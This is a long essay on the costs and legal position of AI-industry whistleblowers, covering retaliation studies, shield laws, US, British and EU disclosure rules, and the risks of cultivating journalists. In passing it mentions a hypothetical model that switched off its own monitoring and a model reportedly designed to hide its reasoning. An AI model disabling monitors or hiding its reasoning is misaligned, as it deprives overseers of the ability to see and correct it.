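Dey and colleagues traced 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site and found that their careers often recovered. The next job was better for 31%, equivalent for 21% and worse for 10%, while another 21% became self-employed. The average gap between jobs was just over a year, and 35% changed industry. People who never found decent work again are less likely to keep an online profile, so actual outcomes are probably somewhat worse. The sample contained only six senior managers, none of whom is known to have moved to an equal or better job.

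In Kenny and Fotaki's survey, about 71% of the 77 people who answered the question said that their industry had blacklisted them. Blacklisting should be easier in AI than in most industries, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and their executives know one another. A researcher who specialises in training the largest models may have only four other possible employers.

But those employers compete fiercely for staff, and several people who criticised OpenAI did well afterwards. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of his public resignation. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed after his memo on security, started an investment firm.

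All three were well known by the time they moved on. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner built careers commenting on AI or investing in it, and neither went back to a frontier AI company. An engineer who is unknown outside her company and wants to keep training models can't conclude much from their success. A rival might value her skills or worry about what she would report next.

### Isolation, health and family

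Beri and Baker looked for signs of what might have discouraged the 30 whistleblowers before they spoke out. Loss of social standing was a factor in 47–77% of cases, about as often as fear of retaliation (43–83%). In *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers*, the journalist Perrigo lists ostracism and "the harsh glare of public attention" among the things that keep AI workers quiet.

Some colleagues avoid a whistleblower because they feel betrayed, and others because they worry that managers will suspect them too. At a company that pays partly in shares, a scandal also costs them money. Prospect's *The true cost of ignoring whistleblowers* (2025) reports that of 931 whistleblowers from Britain's National Health Service who had contacted a charity's advice line since 2017, eight said their organisation had thanked them. That is very few, even allowing for the fact that people whose employers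 thank them rarely need an advice line.

The law can do little about this. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, one of which found that support from government agencies and charities did not seem to reduce bullying by colleagues.

Studies have found poor health among many whistleblowers. Edirisinghe and colleagues cite one in which 84% had suffered severe depression or anxiety. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare* cites a study of 27 Dutch whistleblowers in which 85% reported severe or very severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression, distrust or sleep problems, and 48% reached clinical levels. About two-thirds of the people Kenny and Fotaki surveyed said their mental health had got worse, and about as many said their physical health had. Of the 58 people they interviewed, only one was certain that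 whistleblowing had not affected their health.

These studies can't show how much of the harm came from the disclosure itself. Thirty of the 34 studies in the review measured people only once, so they have no record of how those people were before they spoke out. A long legal fight or a year without work would make many people ill, whether or not they had blown the whistle. People who are still suffering also have more reason to join the groups through which researchers find whistleblowers.

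Whistleblowers' families suffer too. Kenny and Fotaki's interviewees described broken marriages and worries about paying for their children's education. One said that his family had supported him but "were tired of hearing me".

Dey and colleagues found no such damage. The whistleblowers did not have noticeably more divorces, traffic violations or trouble with the law than the coworkers they were matched with. This comparison is better designed because it has a control group and does not rely on self-reports. But it is also crude, since public records don't show whether someone has trouble sleeping or has lost friends.

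### Why famous cases mislead

Estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation depend heavily on where researchers look for whistleblowers. The first row of the table comes from a survey of American workers that the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, has summarised.

| Whistleblowers studied | How researchers found them | Share reporting or known to have suffered retaliation |
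|---|---|---|
| US workers who had reported wrongdoing, 2011 (CFA Institute) | A survey of the general workforce | 22% |
| Employees at a US military base (Edirisinghe and colleagues) | A study of one workplace | 37% |
| 30 notable cases (Beri and Baker) | Lists of well-known whistleblowers | 57–67% |
| 897 employees who reported internally and later sued (Dey and colleagues) | Court documents | About 80% |
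| 17 named employees in fraud cases (Dyck and colleagues) | Press coverage of large alleged frauds | 82% |

The studies define retaliation differently, so the exact gaps between them mean little, but the overall pattern makes sense. When a manager listens and fixes the problem, nobody sues and no newspaper reports it. Such cases can appear in a workforce survey but hardly ever in court records or on a list of famous whistleblowers. Kenny and Fotaki's survey is even more selective. Everyone in it had already lost their position, so it can't show how often whistleblowers do.

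Samples of famous cases can also make whistleblowing look safer than it is. Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only successful tips. Someone who lost her job over a warning that everyone ignored would not appear in such a sample. Fame brings benefits that most whistleblowers never get, such as book contracts, invitations to speak and offers of free legal help. An unknown whistleblower whose employer reacts badly could fare worse than the famous cases suggest.

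An AI insider therefore has to ask which group in the table she would belong to. An engineer who tells her manager about a broken test is probably closer to the first row. If she accuses executives of hiding a danger and they refuse to act, she moves closer to the last row.

Exaggerated fears also do harm by discouraging people from reporting. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a review of research on people's willingness to report, lists 15 studies in which people who expected personal harm, such as losing money or a job, were less willing. In the 2011 survey, 46% of those who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet gave fear of retaliation as the reason, while about half that percentage of those who reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation. Some of those who kept quiet may have overestimated the risk, though others may have judged correctly that their own managers were worse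 than average.

### Friends, housemates and visas

AI researchers in San Francisco are often friends with their colleagues. Beri and Baker call the industry relatively tight-knit and quote Aschenbrenner's remark that the city "already feels like a peculiar AI-researcher-college-town". Some researchers share houses with people from their own company or a rival one, though nobody has measured how common this is. Someone who reports a housemate's project may see that housemate at home the same evening, and may have to move if the friendship ends.

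Gossip also spreads quickly in such a small group. In a larger industry, Jasmine Wang could move to a company where nobody had heard the rumours she described after the October dismissals.

Employees who believe in the company's mission face a difficulty that most whistleblowers don't. Many people join a frontier AI company because they think someone will build very powerful AI and it had better be someone careful. If they expose a failure at the company they consider the most careful, they may help a more reckless competitor. Friends who share that view may see the disclosure as a betrayal of the cause. Edirisinghe and colleagues describe something similar in the armed forces, where people may treat a report as a betrayal of military values.

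Doubts are more common inside these companies than an isolated employee might think. Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employers' approach to AI. If Jacob Coxon is right that senior staff sound calmer in public than in private, a researcher who hears only their public statements may think she is alone. One advantage of joint letters like the one in July 2026 is that colleagues would find it hard to shun a thousand signatories.

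For foreign staff, the most urgent problem may be their visa. A worker on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled foreign employees, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The whistleblowers Dey and colleagues traced took just over a year on average to start their next job. AI researchers may find work faster, but one whose dismissal is in the news has only two months to persuade a new employer to sponsor her. If she fails, she may have to leave her home and friends, and her partner and children may have to go with her.

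### The argument for staying inside

A safety researcher may think losing influence is worse than losing money. As an employee, she can persuade engineers to use a safer training method, get a test added before a release, or argue with an executive while a decision is still open. After she leaves, she may be able to publish one important warning, but she will learn little new. The company may also replace her with someone who worries less about safety.

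The same reasoning applies to smaller acts of candour. If an employee says something alarming in an interview, the company may stop letting her give interviews, and one headline may not be worth that. She can also reason that large companies are not very consistent, so a nervous press office is little evidence of whether the engineers who train the models will take her advice.

This argument is serious and probably right for some people, but it applies equally well every year. Next year she will be more senior and have more influence to protect, so she will have even more reason to keep quiet. Unless she decides in advance what would make her speak, she may never do it, whatever she sees. Staying also pays far better than leaving, so she should be suspicious of how convincing the argument seems.

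Her silence can also mislead people outside the company. Companies cite their safety teams as a reason for the public to trust them. If members of those teams privately think the whole race is reckless, then by staying they reassure people who ought to be worried. A defender of staying can reply that one resignation rarely changes this, because the company would still employ many people whose work it could describe as safety research. It would also have lost one of the few who pushed for more.

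Recent cases support both sides. Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon without leaving Anthropic, so employees who stay don't always have to keep quiet. But Alex Turner tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal from the inside and failed. These cases can't show how often persuasion works, because outsiders can't count the times an executive quietly changes a plan after a private conversation.

An insider can also lose her influence without leaving. Of the 92 people in Kenny and Fotaki's survey, 57 said that their employer had demoted them or given them more menial work. An AI company could reduce a researcher's influence without changing her pay or title, by leaving her out of meetings or giving her less computing power for her experiments. Where staff share information only with those who need it, she would also stop hearing about the problems she might have reported.

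A researcher who is hard to replace and saves up her influence for one important warning may find that it protects her less than she expected. Edirisinghe and colleagues describe a theory that whistleblowers are in a stronger position when their organisation depends on them, but the studies they reviewed often found no significant effect of pay or length of service on what happened to whistleblowers afterwards.

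## How conversations with journalists work and what the law makes of them

An insider who has raised a concern with her managers, or given up on them, may consider telling a journalist. Agreeing terms beforehand gives her some control over what the journalist publishes, but it does not improve her legal position. In the United States, she usually has less legal protection for telling a journalist than for telling a regulator the same thing.

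### The terms a source can agree

By default, anything a person tells a journalist is on the record, so the journalist may publish it with the person's name. Other terms apply only if the journalist accepts them, so a source needs to ask for them before saying anything sensitive. In October 2025 Lindsey Halligan, then a federal prosecutor, messaged the legal journalist Anna Bower about a case Halligan was prosecuting, and said only days later that the whole exchange was off the record. Bower had never agreed to that, and she published the messages.

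Suppose Dana Reyes, an engineer at an invented company called Northfield, tells a reporter, "We released the model before we finished the safety tests." The table shows what a newspaper could print under each term.

| Term | What the newspaper could print |
|---|---|
| On the record | "We released the model before we finished the safety tests," said Dana Reyes, an engineer at Northfield. |
| On background, with quotation | "We released the model before we finished the safety tests," said an engineer at Northfield. |
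| On background, paraphrase only | Northfield released the model before finishing its safety tests, according to a person with direct knowledge of the release. |
| Off the record | Nothing, unless the reporter learns it from someone else |
| Embargo until 9 a.m. on Tuesday | Whichever version they agreed, but not before then |

People use terms such as "deep background" and "off the record" differently. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with the Press* defines "deep background" as information a reporter may not publish, while many journalists use it for information they may print without attributing it to anyone. Some sources say "off the record" when they mean "on background". A source is safer asking the journalist in plain words how they will describe her, and whether they will quote or paraphrase her. The handbook recommends getting the answers in writing, although that leaves a record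 that the two were in contact.

A more specific description of a source is more convincing, but it also makes the source easier to identify. "An employee at Northfield" could be any of 2,000 people, but "a member of Northfield's safety team" might be one of 12.

### What the terms leave uncovered

These terms limit what a journalist may publish. They do not stop the journalist from telling an editor or anyone else who the source is, so a source who wants the contact itself kept secret has to ask for that too. Something said off the record can also be published if the reporter, now knowing what to ask, gets it from someone else.

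The information itself can also identify a source, even if she has an agreement with the reporter. The Government Accountability Project's *Working with Whistleblowers as a Journalist* warns that a detail only one person could have known can be "as much of a signature as their name". A reporter can expose a source just by asking the source's colleagues about that detail.

Journalists keep these agreements mainly to protect their reputations, because a journalist who betrays a source will have trouble finding another. Courts occasionally enforce the agreements too. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working on a campaign for governor of Minnesota, gave reporters court records about a rival candidate in return for a promise of anonymity. Editors at two newspapers overruled their reporters and named him, and he lost his job the same day. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the First Amendment did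 not prevent him from suing, and he won $200,000 about ten years after the articles appeared.

### What a journalist needs before publishing

Before printing a serious accusation, careful journalists and their editors ask how the source knows, whether any documents support her, and whether a second person can confirm the story. Some publications always require a second source, while others make exceptions. Reyes has direct knowledge if she saw the test schedule herself, but if she heard about it at lunch, the reporter has only a tip and must find someone who saw it. The weakness of Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about Microsoft in 2024 was that it concerned what "some employees believed".

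A case involving the aircraft maker Boeing shows how the process can work. In 2007 Andrea James, a reporter at the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, was looking into whether Boeing's internal financial controls met the requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Appeals court judge Barry Silverman (2011) described what happened in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, accepting the employees' version of disputed facts, as the procedure required.

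Matthew Neumann, a Boeing auditor, told James that he felt pressure to approve the company's controls. She asked whether he knew of any serious weakness that had gone unreported, or any manager who had told an auditor to change a finding, but he had no specific examples. Another auditor, Nicholas Tides, later sent her emails recording the concerns he had raised with managers, along with internal policies. The article, published that July, reported that Boeing had failed for three years to prove it could protect its computer systems from manipulation, theft and fraud.

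Documents like those Tides sent make a story much stronger. They are also usually confidential, so the evidence most useful to the journalist tends to be the riskiest for the source to hand over.

Before publishing, the journalist normally asks the company for comment. This gives the company a fair chance to respond if the story is wrong, but the company also learns that somebody has talked. The Tech Worker Handbook notes that this usually happens at the end of the reporting, and suggests that sources ask the journalist in advance when it will be.

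### How far shield laws protect a source's name

A shield law allows a journalist to refuse to identify a source in court. Every state except Wyoming has some form of this protection, according to the media critic Dan Kennedy in *PRESS Act*. California's is in the state constitution. In 2006 a California appeals court refused to let Apple obtain the emails of websites that had published details of an unreleased product, although Apple said the details were trade secrets. An AI company that went to California's courts to identify a leaker would face the same obstacle.

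Federal courts are less predictable, because Congress has never passed a shield law. The PRESS Act would have stopped federal courts and agencies from forcing journalists to reveal their sources. The House passed it unanimously in 2024, but Senator Tom Cotton blocked it that December at Donald Trump's urging. The Freedom of the Press Foundation was still asking for it in November 2026, in *New Congress must prioritize press freedom*. According to Kennedy, three New York Times journalists received subpoenas in July ordering them to name their sources, after they had reported on security problems aboard the new Air Force One.

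Private lawsuits can also lead to demands that a journalist name a source. A scientist who sued the government over leaks about an FBI investigation of her tried to make the former Fox News reporter Catherine Herridge identify her source. Herridge refused, and a judge held her in contempt and fined her $800 a day. The fine was on hold in late August 2026, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Release sealed documents in Herridge reporter’s privilege case*. An AI company that sued a suspected leaker in federal court could try the same thing, but it might fail because many federal judges recognise a limited right to protect sources even without a statute.

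A shield law also doesn't stop a company from searching its own records. Once Boeing suspected that employees were talking to the press, it monitored Tides's and Neumann's work computers and email accounts and found their messages to James, so it did not need her to name anyone.

### Why American whistleblower law stops short of the press

Boeing dismissed both auditors in the autumn of 2007 for releasing company information without approval, and they sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. In May 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against them. The provision they relied on covers reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, and Judge Silverman wrote that "leaks to the media are not protected."

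The auditors had pointed out that the act protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or an agency, and a newspaper article may well do that. The court answered that this reading would protect telling almost anyone, which would make the list of recipients pointless. It also compared the act with the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees, which covers "any disclosure" of certain kinds of wrongdoing. Courts have read those words to include the press, so Congress evidently knew how to protect disclosures to the press.

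That reading of the text is convincing, but the policy behind it is easier to dispute. The court thought that Congress wanted to protect reports to people able to act on them. A newspaper cannot correct an audit, but its coverage may push an agency to act on a report it had ignored. The auditors had not argued that a neighbouring clause of the act might protect some disclosures to the media, so the court left that question open.

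Both auditors had complained to managers for months before the article appeared, and Sarbanes-Oxley does cover reports to managers about suspected violations. But Boeing mentioned only the rules on confidential information and press contact in its dismissal letters. An insider who reports a problem internally and then tells a journalist may therefore give her employer a lawful reason to dismiss her that is much easier to prove than poor performance.

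California's SB 53 also does not list the press among those who can receive a protected report. The law bans company rules or contracts that prevent the reports it covers, as quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff of AI companies. But companies can still forbid staff to talk to journalists. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not explicitly protect going public, even when the danger is imminent.

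Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, does not mention the press either, but it protects testimony to a public body holding a hearing. An employee could have a claim if her employer dismissed her for describing a suspected violation of law at an open hearing attended by reporters, but probably not if it dismissed her for telling the same reporters privately.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill before the U.S. Congress, would not change this, because journalists are not among the recipients it lists. Gitau and colleagues want to add protection for going public in three situations:

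- The insider has already reported the problem and nobody has acted within a reasonable time.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

They would exclude classified information. They call protection for going directly to the public unprecedented in the United States. That is too strong given how courts have treated federal employees, but it fits the laws that AI insiders are most likely to rely on. They mainly argue that an employee now has to choose between official channels that may not work and a disclosure that leaves her with no protection.

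The third situation is the hardest to defend because so many people could claim to be in it. Everyone who answered AIWI's survey doubted the government's ability to respond. If a court found that doubt reasonable, few of them would need to report to anyone before calling a newspaper. A company can't undo a mistaken publication. The first two situations would cover most serious cases with less risk.

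### Trade secrets and talk about working conditions

Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to officials and lawyers, but not to the press. The immunity, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. The information can reach an official "indirectly", but publishing it in a newspaper does not qualify because that is not a disclosure in confidence. The immunity also does not excuse someone who broke into a system to get the secret.

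Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains it. A company that does neither can still sue the employee, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from her under the federal law.

Stealing a trade secret is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Prosecutors must show that the person meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically from the secret, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. Someone who gives a journalist a safety report to warn the public does not obviously meet that test, so a civil lawsuit is a more realistic danger than prosecution.

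American labour law protects some conversations with journalists. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to the press. It excludes contractors and supervisors. California also forbids employers to punish people for disclosing information about working conditions, unless the information is a trade secret or otherwise proprietary.

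An engineer who tells a reporter, on behalf of her team, that everyone is working 90-hour weeks before a release has a good claim to protection, but probably not if she says that the model is dangerous. In a 1953 case, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal because they had criticised the product and not their working conditions. AI insiders could try to connect safety to working conditions, for example by explaining that exhausted testers miss things, but most warnings about AI concern what a model might do to people outside the company.

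### When British and EU law protect going public

Britain and the EU both protect some disclosures to the press. The British rules are in sections 43G (*Disclosure in other cases*) and 43H of the Employment Rights Act 1996. Section 43H deals with exceptionally serious failures. The EU's conditions are in Article 15 (*Public disclosures*) of its whistleblower directive.

| | Britain | EU directive |
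|---|---|---|
| Subject | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and some other failures | Breaches of the EU laws that the directive covers, including the AI Act |
| After an earlier report | She has told her employer or an official regulator | She has told an authority, which did not act appropriately in time |
| Without an earlier report | She reasonably expects punishment for reporting or, if no official regulator covers the problem, the destruction or concealment of evidence | She has reasonable grounds to expect retaliation, or to think that an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach |
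| Urgent cases | The failure is exceptionally serious | The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest |
| Other tests | She believes the information is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, and behaves reasonably in all the circumstances | She has reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that disclosing it is necessary to reveal the breach |

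In the earlier example, a company's unreleased model sometimes switched off its own monitoring. If an engineer in London told her manager about this and nothing changed, she could take the story to a newspaper and might be protected even though the company had broken no law, because British law covers dangers to health and safety. This matters for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. An engineer in Paris would need reason to believe that the company had breached the AI Act, and she would normally have to go to an authority, not just her manager, before going to a newspaper.

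The London engineer would be taking a different risk, because an employment tribunal decides only afterwards whether she acted reasonably. It considers whom she told, how serious the problem was, whether it was likely to continue, and how her employer had responded to any earlier report. Telling a specialist reporter about the disabled monitoring looks more reasonable than posting the company's code online. Section 43H, which covers exceptionally serious failures, does not require an earlier report, but it does not define "exceptionally serious", so she would have to guess what a tribunal would accept.

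Her feelings about the company would matter less, because Parliament removed the requirement of good faith in 2013. A tribunal can still reduce her compensation by up to a quarter if she acted in bad faith, and she would lose protection under either section if she sold the story for personal gain.

EU law gives more protection to someone who meets its conditions. Under *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a company cannot successfully sue her for breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary. If she shows that she made the disclosure and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its actions. She can still be prosecuted if getting the information was itself a crime. Article 15 does not apply where a country has its own system to protect people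 who give information directly to the press, as Sweden does.

### What company rules say about the press

Boeing's policy told employees to refer "inquiries of any kind from the news media" to its communications department. Read literally, the rule covered even an auditor whom a reporter asked to explain a published law. Google's published code of conduct has been narrower. It tells staff not to disclose confidential information or give the impression that they speak for Google without authorisation, including in contact with the press. OpenAI's reporting policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

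Companies have ordinary reasons for restricting how staff talk to journalists. A researcher may be wrong about a project she only partly understands, and readers may take her guess for the company's position. An executive's remark can affect the share price. A rule against speaking for the company deals with those problems, but a ban on any contact also stops staff from helping journalists understand published research.

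One promise in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI might reach further. Signatories agree not to retaliate against anyone "publishing or providing information" about systemic risks from their models to competent authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the part of the code that covers safety, and Meta did not sign the code. Despite the word "publishing", the promise seems to cover only reports to authorities, since it mentions them as recipients and Kodama and Chen describe it that way. An insider would therefore be unwise to rely on it to protect her job if she goes public.

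AI companies also investigate leaks. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026 after an investigation. American law often lets a company treat an employee who exposed a danger the same way as one who sold secrets.

### Public facts, opinions and confidential information

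The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers, though many employees assume it protects whatever they say to a newspaper. Their risk depends mainly on what they say and what they have signed.

Talking about public facts carries the least risk. If an engineer explains how pretraining works, or what a company's published safety report means, she reveals no secret and breaks no NDA. She might still break her employer's rule on press contact, and in most US states her employer can dismiss her for that.

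Giving an opinion about her employer is riskier. If she has signed a non-disparagement clause, even fair criticism may breach it. Defamation law allows opinions, but it can apply if she implies a false factual claim. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and its courts have read this broadly, so an employee there who publicly supports AI regulation has some protection. She would have less if she simply called her managers reckless. Much depends on what the employer tolerates. Evan Hubinger, for example, criticised Anthropic publicly without having to leave.

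An employee takes the greatest risk when she passes on confidential information, because the company can dismiss her, sue her for breach of contract and possibly sue her over trade secrets. It may be able to do so even if the information is important and she gave it to an honest reporter on the strictest terms.

A source can move from giving an opinion to confirming a fact without noticing. A reporter who suspects that Northfield rushed its release may ask Reyes why the company didn't wait for the safety tests. If she answers that managers were worried about a competitor, she may think she has given only an opinion about their motives, but she has also confirmed that the tests were unfinished.

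## The argument that earlier contact with a journalist makes disclosure easier

An insider who decides to tell a journalist about a danger has to choose whom to call and on what terms, often while frightened and in a hurry. One proposed remedy is to get to know a journalist long before having anything to disclose. *Why Talk to Journalists* (utilistrutil, 2025), a forum post from that November, argues for this. Its pseudonymous author is a journalist who covers AI and was writing for people who work on AI safety, many of whom avoid the press.

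Most of the post is about ordinary media work, such as explaining research so that articles about AI improve. A single paragraph deals with whistleblowing, and its argument has four steps:

1. Some people justify working at a frontier AI company by the thought that they could blow the whistle if they had to.
2. Blowing the whistle is very difficult.
3. Calling a journalist for the first time is one of the difficulties.
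4. Low-stakes conversations beforehand remove that difficulty.

The author concludes that anyone who might blow the whistle one day should start talking to a journalist now, so that they have "one fewer excuse if the time comes". This follows only if the benefits of early contact outweigh the risks, which the author does not argue. An insider could lose her job over a harmless chat with a reporter, for example, and that would not make disclosure any easier.

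### Practice, trust and being believed

Prior contact could help in three ways, which the post does not separate. The simplest is that it gives an insider practice. After a few interviews, she knows to agree terms before she speaks, recognises a leading question, and knows she can refuse to answer it. She can learn this from any journalist by talking about subjects her employer lets her discuss.

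Earlier contact could also give her reason to trust a particular journalist. If she gives a reporter a trivial remark on background and it appears as they agreed, she has some evidence that the reporter keeps agreements. The evidence is weak, because the reporter gives up nothing by keeping a promise about a trivial remark. She can also learn a good deal about the reporter without contact, by reading the reporter's articles on subjects she knows well. The reporter may also have moved to another beat by the time she has something to disclose.

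Finally, the journalist might be more willing to believe her. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Making Contact With a Journalist* says reporters may receive dozens of tips a day, so it advises strangers to write a short subject line that stands out. A reporter is more likely to open a message from someone who has been right before. But almost any reporter who covers AI would reply quickly to an engineer who could prove she worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and editors would still want documents or a second source. Being known probably helps a contractor at an obscure testing firm more than it helps that engineer.

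The risks of earlier contact also vary. Practice at dealing with journalists needs no secrecy. But an insider who wants to be believed because of her record needs a reporter who knows who she is and remembers what she said before, and that usually means a history of messages. The kinds of contact that would help most with a disclosure therefore leave the most evidence for a company investigator to find.

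### Do people justify their jobs this way?

The author's evidence that employees justify staying at a company by the option of speaking out later is personal experience. The claim is plausible, since the usual argument for staying is that a worried employee can do more good inside, and this option makes staying easier to defend. Nobody has measured how many people think this way.

The practical advice would hold even if very few did, because an insider may want to be able to blow the whistle whatever her reasons for taking the job. The claim adds moral pressure, because if the possibility of speaking out is what makes her job acceptable, she ought to make sure that she could actually do it.

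Having a reporter's phone number is a poor way to do that, though. It could make things worse by letting her feel prepared without making her more likely to call. Writing down now what would make her speak is a better test of whether she means it, and she can keep what she writes private.

### Is the first call a serious obstacle?

Whistleblowers risk their jobs, shares, friendships and health, and the law protects only some of them. But there is little evidence that contacting a journalist for the first time accounts for much of the difficulty. Perrigo, a journalist who would probably notice if it did, lists restrictive NDAs, ostracism and public attention, but not unfamiliarity with reporters. The author, utilistrutil, promised a later post on why whistleblowing is so difficult, but their page of posts did not show one a year later.

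The mechanics of contacting a journalist are also easy to learn. The Tech Worker Handbook recommends creating an email address that mentions neither the sender's name nor their employer, using a secure channel, and writing that short subject line. These steps probably wouldn't deter someone who is ready to give up $2 million in equity.

However, research on whistleblowers cannot detect people who gave up at this point. An engineer who drafted a message to a reporter and then deleted it does not appear in any court record or list of famous cases.

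People in AI safety may also be unusually wary of the press. The author blames part of this on a dispute in 2020, when the New York Times reporter Cade Metz was preparing an article that would have revealed the real name of Scott Alexander, a blogger popular in this community. GreaterWrong's *Journalism* collects about thirty LessWrong forum posts on the subject, and the four highest-scoring all concern Metz or that dispute. This supports the author's view that readers have generalised too much from one case. If so, a few uneventful conversations with a competent reporter could correct an exaggerated fear.

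Some disclosures don't need a journalist. Jacob Coxon reached a huge audience by posting on X. Publishing directly suits someone who is willing to be named and mainly has opinions to offer. A reporter is more useful to an insider who wants to stay anonymous or has documents that need checking and redacting. That insider could also go to a regulator, in which case knowing a journalist would not help.

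### Does easy practice prepare people for a hard conversation?

An insider who explains a published paper to a journalist has no secret to protect and can be quoted by name, but if she hands over an internal test result, a careless detail may identify her.

She also has more bargaining power when she has documents to disclose. A commenter on *Advice for journalists*, another LessWrong post, notes that when an expert declines an interview, the journalist usually looks for another expert. An insider with unique documents is much harder to replace. The Tech Worker Handbook advises sources with good information to insist on their conditions, because the journalist can wait. A person who has only spoken to journalists as a replaceable expert may not realise how much she can ask for.

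Practice should still help somewhat. Agreeing terms before speaking is the same habit in both conversations, and forgetting to do it is less harmful when the subject is a published paper. But this doesn't justify the post's claim that such practice would make disclosure "much easier".

### Contact can bring suspicion

Several frontier AI companies restrict what staff may say to the press, and some have dismissed people for leaking. An insider who talks to a reporter about public facts may therefore break a company rule before she has exposed anything. Even if she breaks no rule, the company may suspect her the next time it looks for a leaker.

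OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over contact with outside evaluators and researchers, not journalists. But the investigation that led to the dismissals apparently began with a news story. Free Press Journal, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI started looking for a leak after a September article on its Astra model, whose design was said to make its reasoning less visible to people. That month, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats.

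In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had no reason to leak what appears to be the same story, because it undermined their work on getting companies to limit such designs. They also said they had not told the media about their dismissals.

Whatever the truth about the three, the reported search matters to anyone thinking of following the post's advice. An employee whose phone held a year of innocent messages to a reporter would have been an obvious suspect. Refusing to unlock the phone, or having set her messages to disappear, would also have looked suspicious.

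The comparison with evaluators suggests both more and less risk for employees who know journalists. Korbak's job included talking to METR, one of the evaluators, while most staff have no permission to talk to reporters. If he was not protected even though the contact was part of his job, an employee with unauthorised contacts should be even less protected. But evaluators need confidential material to do their work, so employees who deal with them have much more to mishandle than those who discuss published research with a journalist, and OpenAI says that the three did mishandle some. The case shows that a company may examine its employees' outside contacts after a leak, but not how often someone loses her job over a harmless acquaintance with a journalist.

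An insider also cannot be sure that conduct her managers tolerate today will be acceptable later. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the evaluators' investigation "in real time", and that behaviour considered normal one month seemed to have become grounds for dismissal the next. OpenAI's main official reason for dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner was that he had shared a document about six months earlier.

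After the October dismissals, OpenAI said its work required "a high degree of trust", the Associated Press reported. A manager who believes that may see an employee's secret friendship with a reporter as a betrayal, even if the employee shared no confidential information.

An employee can stay within the rules by asking the press office for permission to give interviews about her published work. This would give her practice talking to a reporter at very little risk. But she would learn almost nothing about how the reporter treats confidential sources, especially if someone from the press office sat in on the call.

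### Anonymous quotes instead of disclosure

The post gives an example of how easily a source can influence an article. In a CNN report on a suicide linked to ChatGPT, a former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, said the top AI companies were "rushing as fast as they can" to release products. The post's author was pleased that this one quote connected the death to the wider race between companies.

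Though the quote may have improved the article, it described no event or decision, and readers could have heard the same opinion from many people who had never worked at OpenAI. Platformer made a similar complaint about the Right to Warn letter. An insider who regularly supplies quotes like this may come to feel that she has done her duty without disclosing the specific thing she knows.

This objection assumes that the insider would otherwise disclose more. Most insiders who make an anonymous remark would probably otherwise say nothing, in which case the remark is a small gain. Someone who has made such a remark may also find it easier to say something more specific later. Nobody has followed insiders over time to find out whether small disclosures lead to larger ones or replace them.

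Anonymous accounts can also contain real information. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter and reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns internally about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The claim is specific, and five sources are harder to dismiss than one. But the article appeared about four years after the earliest of those warnings, and only after OpenAI had disclosed finding a recording device in an executive conference room.

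### What the journalist wants

utilistrutil is candid about how journalists see their sources. The post lists reasons why people talk, including attention, gossip, status, and an employee's wish to feel power over a boss. It explains that journalists try to work out these motives partly "to keep sources invested in the relationship". Another AI journalist, puzzled that people share compromising information, told the author that "no reasonable person would do this."

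One reader found the list cynical and objected that people often act out of conscience. The author agreed that some sources do. In a discussion with other readers of *Why Talk to Journalists*, the author said journalists are motivated more by "career success", such as getting a big scoop, than by pushing a political agenda.

An insider may therefore think she is making a friend while the reporter is cultivating a source. The relationship can be both, and the reporter need not have bad motives. But their interests differ when she wants to wait for an internal investigation and the reporter fears that a competitor will publish first, or when the detail that would make the story convincing would also identify her.

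Familiarity also makes it harder to say no to a reporter. Someone who has traded industry gossip with a reporter for a year may confirm a rumour out of politeness, when they could easily have refused a stranger. They would then have passed on confidential information about something too minor to be worth the risk.

Reporters who cover AI, like the author, benefit when more insiders call them, and they do not lose their jobs if a company objects. This does not weaken the argument, but it relies on the unstated assumption that early contact carries little risk, and insiders should be slower to accept that from someone who would not bear the risk.

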